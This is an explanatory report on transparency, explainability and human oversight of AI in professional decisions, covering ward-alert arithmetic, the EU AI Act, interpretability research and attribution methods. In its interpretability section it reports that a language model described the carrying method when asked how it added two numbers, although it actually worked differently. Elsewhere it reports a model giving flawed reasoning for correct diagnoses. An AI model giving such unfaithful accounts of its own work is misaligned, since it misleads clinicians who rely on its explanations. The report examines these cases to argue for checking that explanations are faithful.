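# Transparency, explainability and human review in AI-assisted professional decisions

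## How professionals decide with AI systems

Doctors, lawyers, lenders and welfare caseworkers increasingly make decisions using the output of AI systems, such as a risk score for a loan applicant, an alert about a hospital patient, or a ranking of the documents a lawyer should read first in a lawsuit. In most of these settings, the software's output is advice, and the professional makes the decision and takes responsibility for it. Critics usually ask for transparency, meaning openness about how a system works, and explainability, meaning understandable reasons for a particular output. Regulators tend to ask for a human reviewer as well. Whether these measures help professionals decide well depends on how professionals make decisions.

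Professional decisions take specialised judgement. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a book chapter on algorithms in medicine, law and finance, separates the questions a model might answer into those that require such judgement and those that don't. Deciding whether a patient has pneumonia takes medical training, but anyone with the admission logs can check whether a patient came back to hospital within thirty days. Engineers once built software for questions that require expertise by writing down experts' rules. A modern predictive model derives its rules from past data, so it may use rules that no expert has looked at.

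The professional also owes a duty to the person affected. A doctor acts for the patient and a lawyer for the client. A loan officer or caseworker owes less, mostly a fair and lawful review of the case. Probabilities alone rarely settle what that duty requires. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection authority, points out that some decisions also depend on ethical concerns, social context and long-term consequences, and gives justice as the example.

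Professionals are also personally accountable for their decisions. A doctor or solicitor can lose the right to practise, and having followed a computer's suggestion is a weak defence. *Shaping Our Tools* includes a warning that automation can reduce a professional's control over an outcome without reducing the blame they face for it. Madeleine Elish calls people in that position "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

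People expect professionals to be able to give reasons. A doctor who tells a patient that her cancer risk is high normally mentions the few findings that matter most, and US law entitles a rejected credit applicant to the main reasons. The expectation is stronger in some fields than in others. Chesterman notes in *AI's "Black Box" Problem* that doctors accept treatments because of good trial results even when nobody is sure how they work. A court, however, has to assess the individual case and generally can't rely instead on a forecast from a large set of similar cases.

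### A deterioration alert on a hospital ward

Suppose a hospital uses a model that alerts staff when a patient is about to deteriorate. The figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The model covers 1,000 patients, of whom 50 will deteriorate. Its sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients who trigger an alert, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of stable patients who don't trigger one, is 90%.

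| | Patient deteriorates | Patient stays stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alerts are right, or about 30%. Stable patients outnumber deteriorating ones by 19 to 1, so false alerts for 10% of the stable patients outnumber correct alerts for 80% of the deteriorating ones. An alert multiplies the odds of deterioration by the sensitivity divided by the false alert rate, which is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. This raises the odds from 1:19 to 8:19, which is a probability of 8 / 27, or about 30%.

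The alert is still quite informative. A patient's risk is 5% overall, 30% if the alert sounds, and about 1.2% if it doesn't.

These percentages depend on the ward as much as on the model. With the same sensitivity and specificity, on a unit where 200 in 1,000 patients deteriorate, the model would give 160 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so two thirds of its alerts would be right. On a quiet ward where only 10 in 1,000 deteriorate, it would give 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so about 7% would be right. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. On the original ward, the model classifies 895 of 1,000 patients correctly (89.5%), whereas a model that never issued an alert would classify 95% correctly.

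Now consider a doctor who receives one of these alerts. What could she want to know?

Much of what a clinician needs to know to judge an alert is about the system, including how often its alerts are right on this ward and for patients like this one, whether the model has changed since it was last tested, and what its developers counted as deterioration and over how many hours. If they counted transfers to intensive care, the model learns doctors' habits along with patients' symptoms, because a transfer is partly a doctor's decision.

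She could also ask which of this patient's readings set off the alert, whether one of them came from a loose sensor, and whether the model had any data on what she can see from the bedside. She has other questions that no explanation of the model will answer, such as what she thought of the patient an hour ago and who will be responsible if she does nothing.

How much of this information a clinician needs depends on how she would respond to the alert. A 30% chance is ample reason for a two-minute visit to the bedside, and in that case she can skip the rest. But it is far too low to justify, on its own, giving a risky drug or the last free bed in intensive care.

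### The parties and what they need to know

The doctor is one of four parties. The provider is the organisation that develops or supplies the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses it under its own authority, here the hospital. The professional, here the doctor, works with the system's output. The affected person, here the patient, is subject to the resulting decision. In lending, the four parties might be a credit-scoring company, a bank, a loan officer and an applicant.

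The provider knows how it built the model but knows little about what happens on the ward, so it needs reports of missed patients, new monitoring equipment, and staff who have muted the alerts. To decide whether to buy the model and where to switch it on, the hospital needs test results from patients who resemble its own, a list of the conditions under which performance drops, and records it can use to check the model later.

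Professionals need enough information to tell a good output from a bad one. *Shaping Our Tools* says this includes the training data, inputs and decision rules, and adds that professionals should be able to see thresholds and set them themselves, where the system is used. In the hospital example, the threshold is the level of estimated risk at which an alert sounds. Lowering it would catch some of the ten missed patients but add to the 95 false alerts. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how many nurses are on shift, which a software company is badly placed to judge.

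Patients need less technical detail than anyone else. They need to know whether an AI system played a part, who is responsible, and how to object. Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026), in *Is accuracy enough?*, surveyed 129 patients and 64 staff in Norwegian clinical neurophysiology, the specialty that tests nerves, muscles and the brain's electrical activity. Among patients, 65% worried that staff would rely too much on the system, and the same share worried that they could not speak to a doctor when they needed one. Just over half (54%) worried about unclear responsibility for errors, and half doubted that staff would understand the system well enough. Only 26% worried that the AI would be worse than a doctor. Staff worried most about responsibility (70%), losing the ability to diagnose without AI (63%) and extra work (52%).

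In free-text answers, both groups said their trust depended on documented clinical performance, representative training data and some understanding of how the system reaches its conclusions. The percentages are uncertain because only 11% of the invited patients replied, and a survey on AI probably attracts people interested in it. But most of these patients' fears were about failures by people or institutions, which a better algorithm would not prevent.

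### Three sources of opacity

Any of these parties may fail to get what they need, and the reasons can vary. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"*, which *Shaping Our Tools* cites, distinguishes between secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the complexity and scale of machine-learning algorithms.

The simplest form of opacity is secrecy, where a company hides its method so that competitors cannot copy it. Chesterman gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. A Wisconsin trial judge ruled out probation because of a high COMPAS score. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence because it found that independent factors supported it, but required that any future use come with a written warning about the program's proprietary nature and the limits of its accuracy. A secret model may be simple, and a court order or a strict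 purchasing contract can require the company to disclose how it works.

Lack of technical training is a different obstacle. Even if the hospital gave the doctor the model's entire code, she would not understand it without training or someone to explain it. Courts and governments have long faced this problem in other technical fields, and they call in experts.

Some models are opaque even to experts. A person with basic statistics can read a logistic regression, which adds up a weighted list of factors and converts the total into a probability. A neural network spreads its calculation over thousands or billions of numbers, few if any of which correspond to anything a clinician would recognise as a reason. Engineers can inspect every number and still be unable to say why a particular patient triggered an alert. They have to infer the reason by comparing inputs with outputs, and the pattern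 may change when the provider updates the model. Chesterman calls this "natural" opacity and uses "complex" for systems that specialists can still understand. His example is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies its programmers could not explain.

The right remedy depends on what prevents people from understanding a system. Disclosure addresses secrecy, but does little to help a doctor who cannot read code or an engineer who cannot interpret a neural network. Confusing these obstacles can also benefit a vendor, who may prefer to cite complexity when the real reason for withholding information is commercial.

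### Automation bias

Even a professional with good information may not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. A doctor shows it if she starts treatment on one of the 95 false alerts although the chart and the patient both look fine, or if she overlooks obvious warning signs in one of the ten missed patients because no alert sounded. The second error is harder to catch afterwards because there is no alert to review. Responding to a false alert is not in itself a sign of bias. A doctor who looks in on all 135 flagged patients makes no mistake, even though she will find 95 of them stable.

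Barot describes a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients, with or without a machine-learning recommendation. When the recommendation was wrong by the standard of a panel of psychiatry experts, clinicians who saw it did worse than clinicians who had none. Overall, clinicians performed about the same with and without the system, and worse than the system alone in both conditions. Clinicians more familiar with such tools followed the recommendations less often, whether the recommendations were right or wrong.

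People also make the opposite error, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, also covered in Barot's review, participants who saw an algorithm make mistakes tended to switch to human forecasts, even when those were wrong more often. The same could happen on the ward, where seven alerts in ten are false. A doctor who learns to ignore the alerts will be right most of the time, but she will also miss the warnings for 40 patients whom the model correctly flagged.

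### Duties and dates under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes some of these needs legal duties, divided between providers and deployers. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital that builds its own model and runs it under its own name is therefore both provider and deployer, while a doctor on its staff would normally be neither.

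The Act's main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, providers must supply instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances that could lower that accuracy. They must also include performance for particular groups "when appropriate" and information on the system's capacity to explain its output "where applicable". For the hospital model, the instructions would probably give the 80% and the 90%, but they would not give the 30%, which depends on the hospital's own mix of patients and which only the hospital can work out.

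The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to follow a system's instructions for use, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and report the risk. They must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to supply systems in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers deals inadequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The objection seems right at least for context, since the hospital, not the provider, decides how many patients each doctor covers.

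These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Act's original timetable had every rule in application by August 2027, but technical standards and national authorities ran late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, moved the dates back:

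- From 2 December 2027, the duties cover the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits.
- From 2 August 2028, they cover AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, which include those on medical devices. The hospital model most likely belongs here.

Because of this classification, the patient might have no right under this article to be told that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. Deployers must tell people this only for Annex III uses, so a lender would have to tell a loan applicant about the model.

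The rules cover a high-risk system that enters service before its compliance date only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. The European Parliament and Council also relaxed the duty on staff training. Providers and deployers must take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

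Hospitals, banks and law firms are making their own arrangements for using AI systems. They have to decide what people should know about a system, such as its test record, its inner workings or the reasons for each output. They also have to decide where to apply human judgement. Professionals could approve each output, or they could form their own view of a case before seeing the output and then compare the two. Alternatively, people at the institution could test the system before deployment and audit it afterwards.

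## Transparency: showing how a system works

People who ask for a transparent AI system may want quite different things, because the literature gives the word at least three meanings.

The broadest definition makes transparency an umbrella term. Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert (2022), in *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities*, examined ten EU laws that impose transparency duties and found that none defines the word. They propose using it to mean openness throughout a system's life, supported by explainability, documentation, record-keeping and data management. Lawyers tend to think of transparency in this way. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, note that the law treats transparency as a means to other ends, such as holding someone accountable, while researchers in explainable AI usually treat it as a property of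 the algorithm.

Computer scientists often use "transparency" much more narrowly, to mean that a person can understand a model's inner workings. Kiseleva and colleagues cite Zachary Lipton, who called transparency the opposite of "black-box-ness". *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) goes further and calls for those workings to be understandable to people without technical training. By that standard, a large neural network is opaque no matter how much its provider publishes about it.

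Transparency as documentation and openness about how a system works lies between the two. Dunker and colleagues use the word this way in their Norwegian survey, where transparency concerns "how" a model works, including its data, logic and validation, and explainability concerns "why" it gave a particular output. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) makes much the same distinction.

Here, transparency means disclosing that a system is in use, how its developers built and tested it, and how it turns inputs into outputs. Explainability means giving reasons for a particular output. Separating the two is useful mainly because a provider can offer either without the other. A company could give three reasons for every alert but release no test results, and it could still claim some transparency under the broader definition that covers both. Another company could publish everything it knows about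 a neural network but be unable to give a reason for any alert.

Transparency in this sense is also easier to check than explainability. Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues (2024), in *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology*, observe that the word "transparency" suggests an objective, measurable property, whereas explainability depends on whether a person feels that a decision makes sense to them. A hospital's purchasing team can see whether a file contains test results for patients over 75. The team would find it harder to check whether an explanation would satisfy the doctor on duty, because that depends partly on the doctor.

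### Five layers of disclosure

A provider can be open about some aspects of a system and silent about others. *Transparency of What?* distinguishes between openness about a system's use, its data, its model and its decisions, the last of which amounts to explainability. Dividing the first three more finely is useful to a professional because each layer of disclosure lets her do something different.

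The most basic disclosure is that an AI system played a part, and professionals aren't always told even this. *Transparency and Accountability*, a textbook chapter on responsible AI engineering, mentions reports of managers who did not know that a screening tool had automatically discarded many applicants for a job opening. A manager who knows about the tool can ask to see the discarded applications, rather than assuming that a person read them all before making the shortlist.

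Transparency also covers the system's purpose and limits. If a provider says it built a deterioration model for adults on general wards, a doctor on a maternity ward can discount its alerts, since heart rate and blood pressure normally change in pregnancy. She can also check what an alert predicts, because a warning about the next six hours calls for a different response from one about the next three days.

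Information about training data helps her judge whether the model has learned from patients like hers. It may also lead her to suspect that the model relies on shortcuts. Dunker and colleagues cite a model that classified skin lesions as malignant because of a ruler in the photograph, another that predicted hip fractures from labels marked "urgent", and a third that identified pneumonia from the type of X-ray equipment. A ruler probably means a dermatologist was already worried enough to measure the lesion. Shortcuts like these can work well at the hospital that supplied the images and fail elsewhere. A written description of the data gives an investigator a starting point, but it may not reveal the problem, because the person who wrote it may never have noticed the rulers.

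A doctor can use test results to judge how far to rely on the system, provided that they are broken down by patient group. The invented ward model from the previous section catches 40 of the 50 patients who deteriorate (80%). Suppose that it catches 27 of the 30 who are over 65 (90%) but only 13 of the 20 younger patients (65%). The younger group then accounts for 7 of the 10 missed patients, so a doctor who knows this will be less reassured by the absence of an alert when her patient is 40. She should also ask for the group sizes, because with only 20 younger patients, the true detection rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere between about 43% and 82%.

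Doctors ask similar questions in practice. *Transparency and Accountability* describes a study of what doctors wanted to know before they would trust an AI system for cancer images. They asked how it compared with human experts, which cases it handled badly, what data its developers had trained it on, whether it had information that they lacked, and whether its judgments leaned in a particular direction compared with their colleagues'. Explaining a single prediction would answer few of these questions.

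The final layer is the calculation itself, which is easy to read in some models and practically impossible in others.

### A scorecard that anyone can recompute

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation from input to output. Doctors have long used point scores of this kind. A hypothetical scorecard might give 2 points for high lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen), 1 point for a heart rate over 110 and 1 point for age over 75, with an alert at 3 points or more.

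| High lactate | Heart rate over 110 | Age over 75 | Score | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0 | No |
| No | Yes | No | 1 | No |
| No | No | Yes | 1 | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2 | No |
| Yes | No | No | 2 | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | 3 | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | Yes |

A doctor can recompute any score in her head. If she works through all eight combinations, she will also see that no patient can trigger an alert without high lactate. An 80-year-old with a heart rate of 140 and normal lactate scores only 2. This flaw, which she could not have found from a published accuracy figure, matters a great deal if the hospital's software treats a missing lactate result as normal. The alert then cannot sound until somebody orders the blood test, and doctors tend to order it for patients they are already worried about.

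The card is easy to follow because its score is additive. The score is 2L + H + A, where L (high lactate), H (fast heart rate) and A (age over 75) each equal 1 if present and 0 if absent, so high lactate adds 2 points whatever the patient's age or heart rate. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) regard additivity as unrealistic for most models in practice. In a more complex model, a fast heart rate might count only in patients over a certain age, and no single number would describe its effect. Even on this card, the alert is less simple than the score, because a fast heart rate changes the alert only if lactate is high and the patient is 75 or younger.

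Still, the doctor does not know why high lactate is worth 2 points. The developers may have rounded the results of a statistical model, or a committee may have picked the number. The points also do not show that high lactate is twice as dangerous as a fast heart rate. A card that gave 5 points for lactate and 2 for each of the other findings, with an alert at 6, would produce the same alerts.

She also cannot tell from the card how often it is right. To find out, someone has to apply it to patients and record what happens to them, just as they would with a neural network.

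Interpretability also depends on the reader. Gyevnar and colleagues say that a reasonably skilled user can interpret a simple linear regression, but that its weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson. Similarly, the doctor can easily follow the scorecard, but her patient may not know what lactate is.

### What researchers can read inside a neural network

Full disclosure does little to make a large neural network understandable. Some developers publish their models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn inputs into outputs. But a model can have 70 billion weights, and a person reading one per second would need more than 2,000 years to read them all.

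Publishing a model's weights is useful even if no one understands them. A hospital that has the weights can run the model on its own past records, and it can keep using a version it has tested instead of receiving an update overnight.

Researchers have recently learned to interpret some of what happens inside these models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at individual responses. They built a substitute model that was easier to interpret, made of "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They then changed features in the original model to test whether its behaviour changed as they expected.

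In one case, researchers described a pregnant patient with symptoms that included high blood pressure and asked a model what other symptom to check for. Features inside the model related to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active and influenced its suggestion, although the model had not written down that diagnosis. In another case, the model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done this, its answer described the method taught in school, carrying the one. A doctor who relied on this explanation would have been misled about how the model did the calculation, even though the sum was correct.

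The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the stand-in reproduces the original imperfectly. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the model itself easier to read. They trained small language models with most of the weights held at zero, which left much simpler connections for people to trace. But the models lost some capability, and the team said that scaling beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the results readable was a challenge.

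A doctor with an alert on her screen can't use either method yet. She also can't assume that post-hoc explanations will make up for this, since Günther and colleagues report that popular post-hoc methods can reveal little about how complex models behave.

### What Article 13 asks for

Article 13 of the EU AI Act covers several of these layers. The European Commission's text requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Besides the purpose and test results mentioned earlier, the instructions for use must cover risks from foreseeable misuse, changes the provider has planned, human oversight measures, and maintenance and updates.

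The duty is weaker for other layers. Providers have to describe the training data only "when appropriate", as with test results for particular groups, and the article does not expressly require them to hand over the calculation. Calero Valdez and colleagues also complain that the Act does not specify how detailed the information about accuracy must be. The instructions go to the deployer, in this case the hospital, and the doctor may see only what the hospital passes on.

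Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether Article 13 also demands explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues, who worked mainly from the Commission's 2021 proposal, think it does. They stress the word "interpret" and treat the instructions for use as an explanation the provider supplies in advance. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) likewise includes model explainability among the article's requirements. Recital 72, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), gives this reading some support, since it says deployers should be able to "understand how the AI system works". But recitals set out a law's aims and do not create duties of their own.

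The article's binding text, however, requires information about a system's technical capacity to explain its output only "where applicable", which could mean where the technology allows it or where the use calls for it. Providers also write the instructions before the system has assessed any of the hospital's patients, so the instructions cannot contain the reasons for a particular alert.

A hospital can interpret an output without those reasons by combining the provider's test results with its own deterioration rate, as in the ward example. On balance, Article 13 seems to require enough information to interpret outputs, but not necessarily a reason for each one. Some affected people have a separate right to an explanation under Article 86 of the Act or under data protection law, which the EU's Court of Justice interpreted in its *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling.

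Providers may not get a clear answer soon. Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed experts on how to align explanation methods with the Act. In *From Regulation to Interaction*, they warn that the Act's lack of technical guidance leaves the obligations unclear. Günther and colleagues expect providers to rely heavily on harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are still developing. Once the EU publishes references to those standards in its Official Journal, providers who follow them will be presumed to comply. The people who write the standards could therefore settle much of this dispute in practice.

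Regulators will have to decide whether common explanation methods are good enough. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that a provider fails Article 13(1) if it relies on one model's ranking of the most important inputs when those inputs are correlated, because retraining the model from a different random starting point can change the top input. No regulator has reviewed this interpretation. It would also have limited effect if Article 13 doesn't require explanations, since a provider could drop the ranking and supply better test results.

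### Objections to disclosure

Companies often object that disclosure would expose their trade secrets. According to Gyevnar and colleagues, many proposed amendments to the AI Act would have added exceptions to its documentation and transparency duties because of conflicts with intellectual property. The concern is reasonable for source code and weights, but it is a poor reason to withhold a system's purpose or the share of younger patients it misses, since neither would let a competitor copy the model. Providers can show more sensitive material to an auditor in confidence.

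Some developers worry that people will game a system once they know how it works. Secrecy offers only limited protection, because people can learn a lot about a model by querying it repeatedly. *Transparency and Accountability* gives the example of a loan applicant who temporarily moves money into an account because a credit model rewards a high balance. It recommends using inputs that affect the outcome and are hard to fake, so that people who try to improve their score also improve their real prospects. The chapter concedes that such inputs aren't always available. A spam filter may have to rely on particular words, and a spammer who knows them can avoid them.

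Too much disclosure can also hinder the people it is meant to help. Calero Valdez and colleagues warn that large amounts of information may lead users to approve of a result without checking it. Article 13 complicates this by requiring instructions that are both "concise" and "complete". Kiseleva and colleagues suggest tailoring disclosure to developers, healthcare professionals and patients. In a hospital, technical staff could receive the full file while doctors see a few lines beside the alert.

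That is sensible, but someone has to decide what the summary includes. The ward model's provider has an incentive to lead with overall accuracy, although the doctor would learn more from how often its alerts are right. The hospital should probably write the summary itself.

A more basic objection is that disclosure is useless to people who can't understand it. *Making the black box society transparent* (2021) accepts that no individual can fully grasp these systems, but concludes that people can understand them collectively. Medicine already works this way to a large extent. Dunker and colleagues point out that nobody expects clinicians to understand how an MRI scanner works, and that neither patients nor doctors question its legitimacy. Clinicians can rely on physicists and engineers who do understand it, and on a long record of tested reliability. The comparison makes AI seem a little better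 understood than it is, because engineers can explain how a scanner produces an image, while even specialists cannot yet explain how a large neural network produces most of its answers.

*Artificial intelligence and the value of transparency* (2021) proposes contestability, meaning that people who can't find out how a system produced an output should at least have a way to challenge it. They still need some disclosure to do this, starting with the inputs. If a doctor can see that a model used a heart rate of 140 to produce an alert, and she knows the reading came from a loose sensor, she can have the alert recalculated even if nobody knows how the model weighs heart rate.

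## Explainability: giving reasons for an output

The doctor who found the loose sensor knows that the heart rate input was wrong, but she may still wonder whether it set off the alert or whether the model would have flagged this patient anyway. To find out, she needs an explanation of this output.

An explanation answers a particular person's question about a particular output. A rejected loan applicant usually wants to know what to change before she applies again. A regulator reviewing the rejection may want to know whether the lender used her ethnicity. A list of the weakest figures in her application could satisfy the applicant but be useless to the regulator. Calling a model "explainable" therefore makes little sense without saying to whom and about what.

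Software commonly produces four kinds of explanation: a score for each input, a change that would have altered the result, a set of similar past cases, and reasons written by a language model.

### Dividing a risk estimate among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the output. SHAP, a leading method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, borrows an idea from game theory. In 1951 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

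Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk from two findings, A and B. The figures are again invented.

| Findings present | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| A alone | 0.20 |
| B alone | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.60 |

A patient with both findings has a risk 0.50 above that of a patient with neither, and the method has to share out that 0.50. The Shapley value of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

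Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs other than i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the model's output when only those inputs are present. The second bracket is the amount i adds to the group. The first bracket weights the groups so that the total is i's average contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added.

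Two findings can arrive in only two orders, so each weight is 1/2. If A arrives first, it raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.20 and adds 0.10. If A arrives second, it raises the risk from 0.30 to 0.60 and adds 0.30, so its average is 0.20. B adds 0.20 if it arrives first and 0.40 if it arrives second, for an average of 0.30. The two shares add up to 0.50, which equals the total increase in risk from 0.10 to 0.60.

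But the shares don't show the doctor the most important fact about this model, which is that A and B add more together than they do separately. A alone adds 0.10 and B alone adds 0.20. The remaining 0.20 appears only when a patient has both, and the formula splits it evenly between them. She would see the same two shares if A always added 0.20 and B always added 0.30. To work out the model's estimate without A, she would naturally subtract 0.20 from 0.60 and get 0.40, but the correct figure is 0.30.

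Interactions between inputs matter in medicine, where two drugs can each be fairly safe alone but dangerous together. Some versions of SHAP report interactions separately, but the list soon becomes too long to read at a bedside. A model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs, not counting larger groups.

### Why attribution methods disagree

Other methods would divide the same estimate differently. One could add each finding to a patient who has neither, and another could remove each finding from the patient who has both. The Shapley calculation also depends on which patient is used for comparison.

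| Method | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each finding to a patient with neither | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Remove each finding from this patient | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Shapley value, compared with a patient with neither | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Shapley value, compared with the average patient on a ward where 10% have A and 90% have B | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

The last row depends on how SHAP handles an absent input, which it normally replaces with values from a comparison group. If A and B occur independently on this ward, the average estimate there is about 0.31, which leaves 0.29 to divide between A and B. Nearly everyone on the ward has B, so B does little to distinguish this patient, and A gets almost all the credit.

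All of these rows are correct, but they measure different things, and the doctor may not know which measure the software is showing her. If her screen showed 0.26 for A and 0.03 for B, she might disregard B, even though the model's estimate would drop from 0.60 to 0.20 without B.

LIME, a method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, adds further choices. It makes many altered copies of a case, runs them through the model, and gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original. It then looks for a simple formula g that comes close to the model f, by minimising

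Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, π(z) is its weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The simple formula serves as the explanation. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, a law review article, point out that mathematics cannot settle how to measure closeness or how heavily to penalise complexity. Two hospitals could therefore run LIME on the same alert and show their doctors different reasons.

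### Counterfactuals, past cases and written reasons

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. Suppose the two-finding model triggers an alert at a risk of 0.25. Without A, the patient's risk would be 0.30 and the alert would still sound. Removing B instead would reduce the risk to 0.20 and prevent the alert. If the threshold were 0.50, removing either finding would prevent it.

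Anyone with access to the model can easily check a counterfactual by changing the input and running the model again. But many different changes may alter the result, and some are of no use to the person affected, such as being ten years younger. Counterfactuals also describe only the model, not the world. For example, a drug that slows the heart might stop an alert without treating the infection that made the heart race.

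Showing similar past cases suits doctors and lawyers, who already reason from precedent. Software that warns a doctor that her patient may deteriorate might also show her the ten most similar earlier patients, three of whom deteriorated. If those three had all just had surgery and her patient has not, she has a good reason to discount the warning. However, the designers have to define "similar", and patients who match on age and blood pressure may differ in ways that matter more. The cases are the basis for the warning only if the model works by comparing patients. If a neural network produced the warning and a separate search found the cases afterwards, the cases are illustrations and don't show how the network reached its result.

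Written reasons from a language model are the most flexible kind, because a doctor can ask follow-up questions in her own words and get answers at the level of detail she wants. But fluent reasons can be wrong even when the output is right. *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters* (Barot, 2024) describes a study by Jin and colleagues in which a model had to describe a medical image, recall relevant knowledge, reason through the case and choose a diagnosis. Its diagnoses were highly accurate, sometimes more so than physicians', but it often misread the images and so gave flawed reasoning for correct diagnoses. A doctor who spots such an error might reject a correct diagnosis.

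### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. A doctor can judge plausibility from her own medical knowledge, but someone has to experiment on the model to judge faithfulness, for instance by changing an input that supposedly mattered and checking whether the output changes.

An implausible explanation can be very useful if it is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model produced its output. If a dermatologist learned that a model had classified a lesion as malignant because of the ruler in the photograph, she would find this absurd and would be right to stop using the model. A plausible but false explanation, such as one citing the lesion's irregular border, would have reassured her.

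Babic and Cohen illustrate the problem with a court clerk. A judge denies a defendant parole, and the defendant asks the clerk why. The clerk notices that everyone granted parole that morning had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison. This defendant had not, so the clerk gives that as the reason. But the clerk doesn't know why the judge denied parole and has only found a pattern that fits the decisions. If everyone granted parole had also worn a blue T-shirt, that explanation would have fitted equally well. We would believe the diploma explanation and dismiss the T-shirt one, even though the evidence for each is the same.

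They argue that LIME and SHAP do much the same as the clerk. These methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the first, and present the simple model's reasons as the original's. The imitation must be wrong somewhere, because if it were perfect, the institution could discard the original model and use the simple one. This is the "bait and switch" of the title, in which people ask to understand a decision and get an account of a different calculation.

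One paper's main example is a fictional law school that admits students on the basis of undergraduate grades and the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The paper fits two models to invented data for 150 applicants: a simple linear model, which misclassifies nine of them, and a small neural network, which misclassifies six. It then uses a straight line to approximate the network's curved boundary between admission and rejection. The line works well near the average applicant, who has an LSAT score of about 165 and a grade average of about 3.6. At an LSAT score of 175, the line implies that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, but the network requires at least 3.4. A rejected student who relied on the line and raised her average only to 3.0 would therefore be rejected again.

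Defenders of LIME can reply that its explanations are only meant to be accurate near the case in question, and that each applicant should get her own line. Babic and Cohen answer that this makes things worse, because applicants who compare their explanations will find that the school has given them inconsistent rules. That criticism seems too harsh, because a curve has a different slope at each point, so two different lines can both be accurate where they touch it. The danger is that people will use a local explanation too far from the case it describes, as an applicant who hopes to improve her scores substantially is likely to do.

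The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield raises a more fundamental objection, which Babic and Cohen discuss at length. She argues that people who face a decision want a justification that follows their community's rules, even if it isn't what actually caused the decision. If a bank's opaque model rejects a borrower whose income and credit score are both too low, the bank can legitimately cite either as the reason.

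Babic and Cohen reply that people need the actual reason to plan. They imagine a pilot following another plane. If the lead pilot says he slowed down because the gap had grown too large, when he really slowed down for thick cloud, the pilot behind will misjudge what the lead pilot will do next time. They also imagine a judge who cites lack of remorse whenever he gives a Black defendant a harsh sentence, but never holds it against white defendants. Each sentence looks justified on its own. Human judges may not know their own motives, so the law can't reasonably require them to disclose those motives, but it can require the actual reasons for a sufficiently simple algorithm's output, because those can be known.

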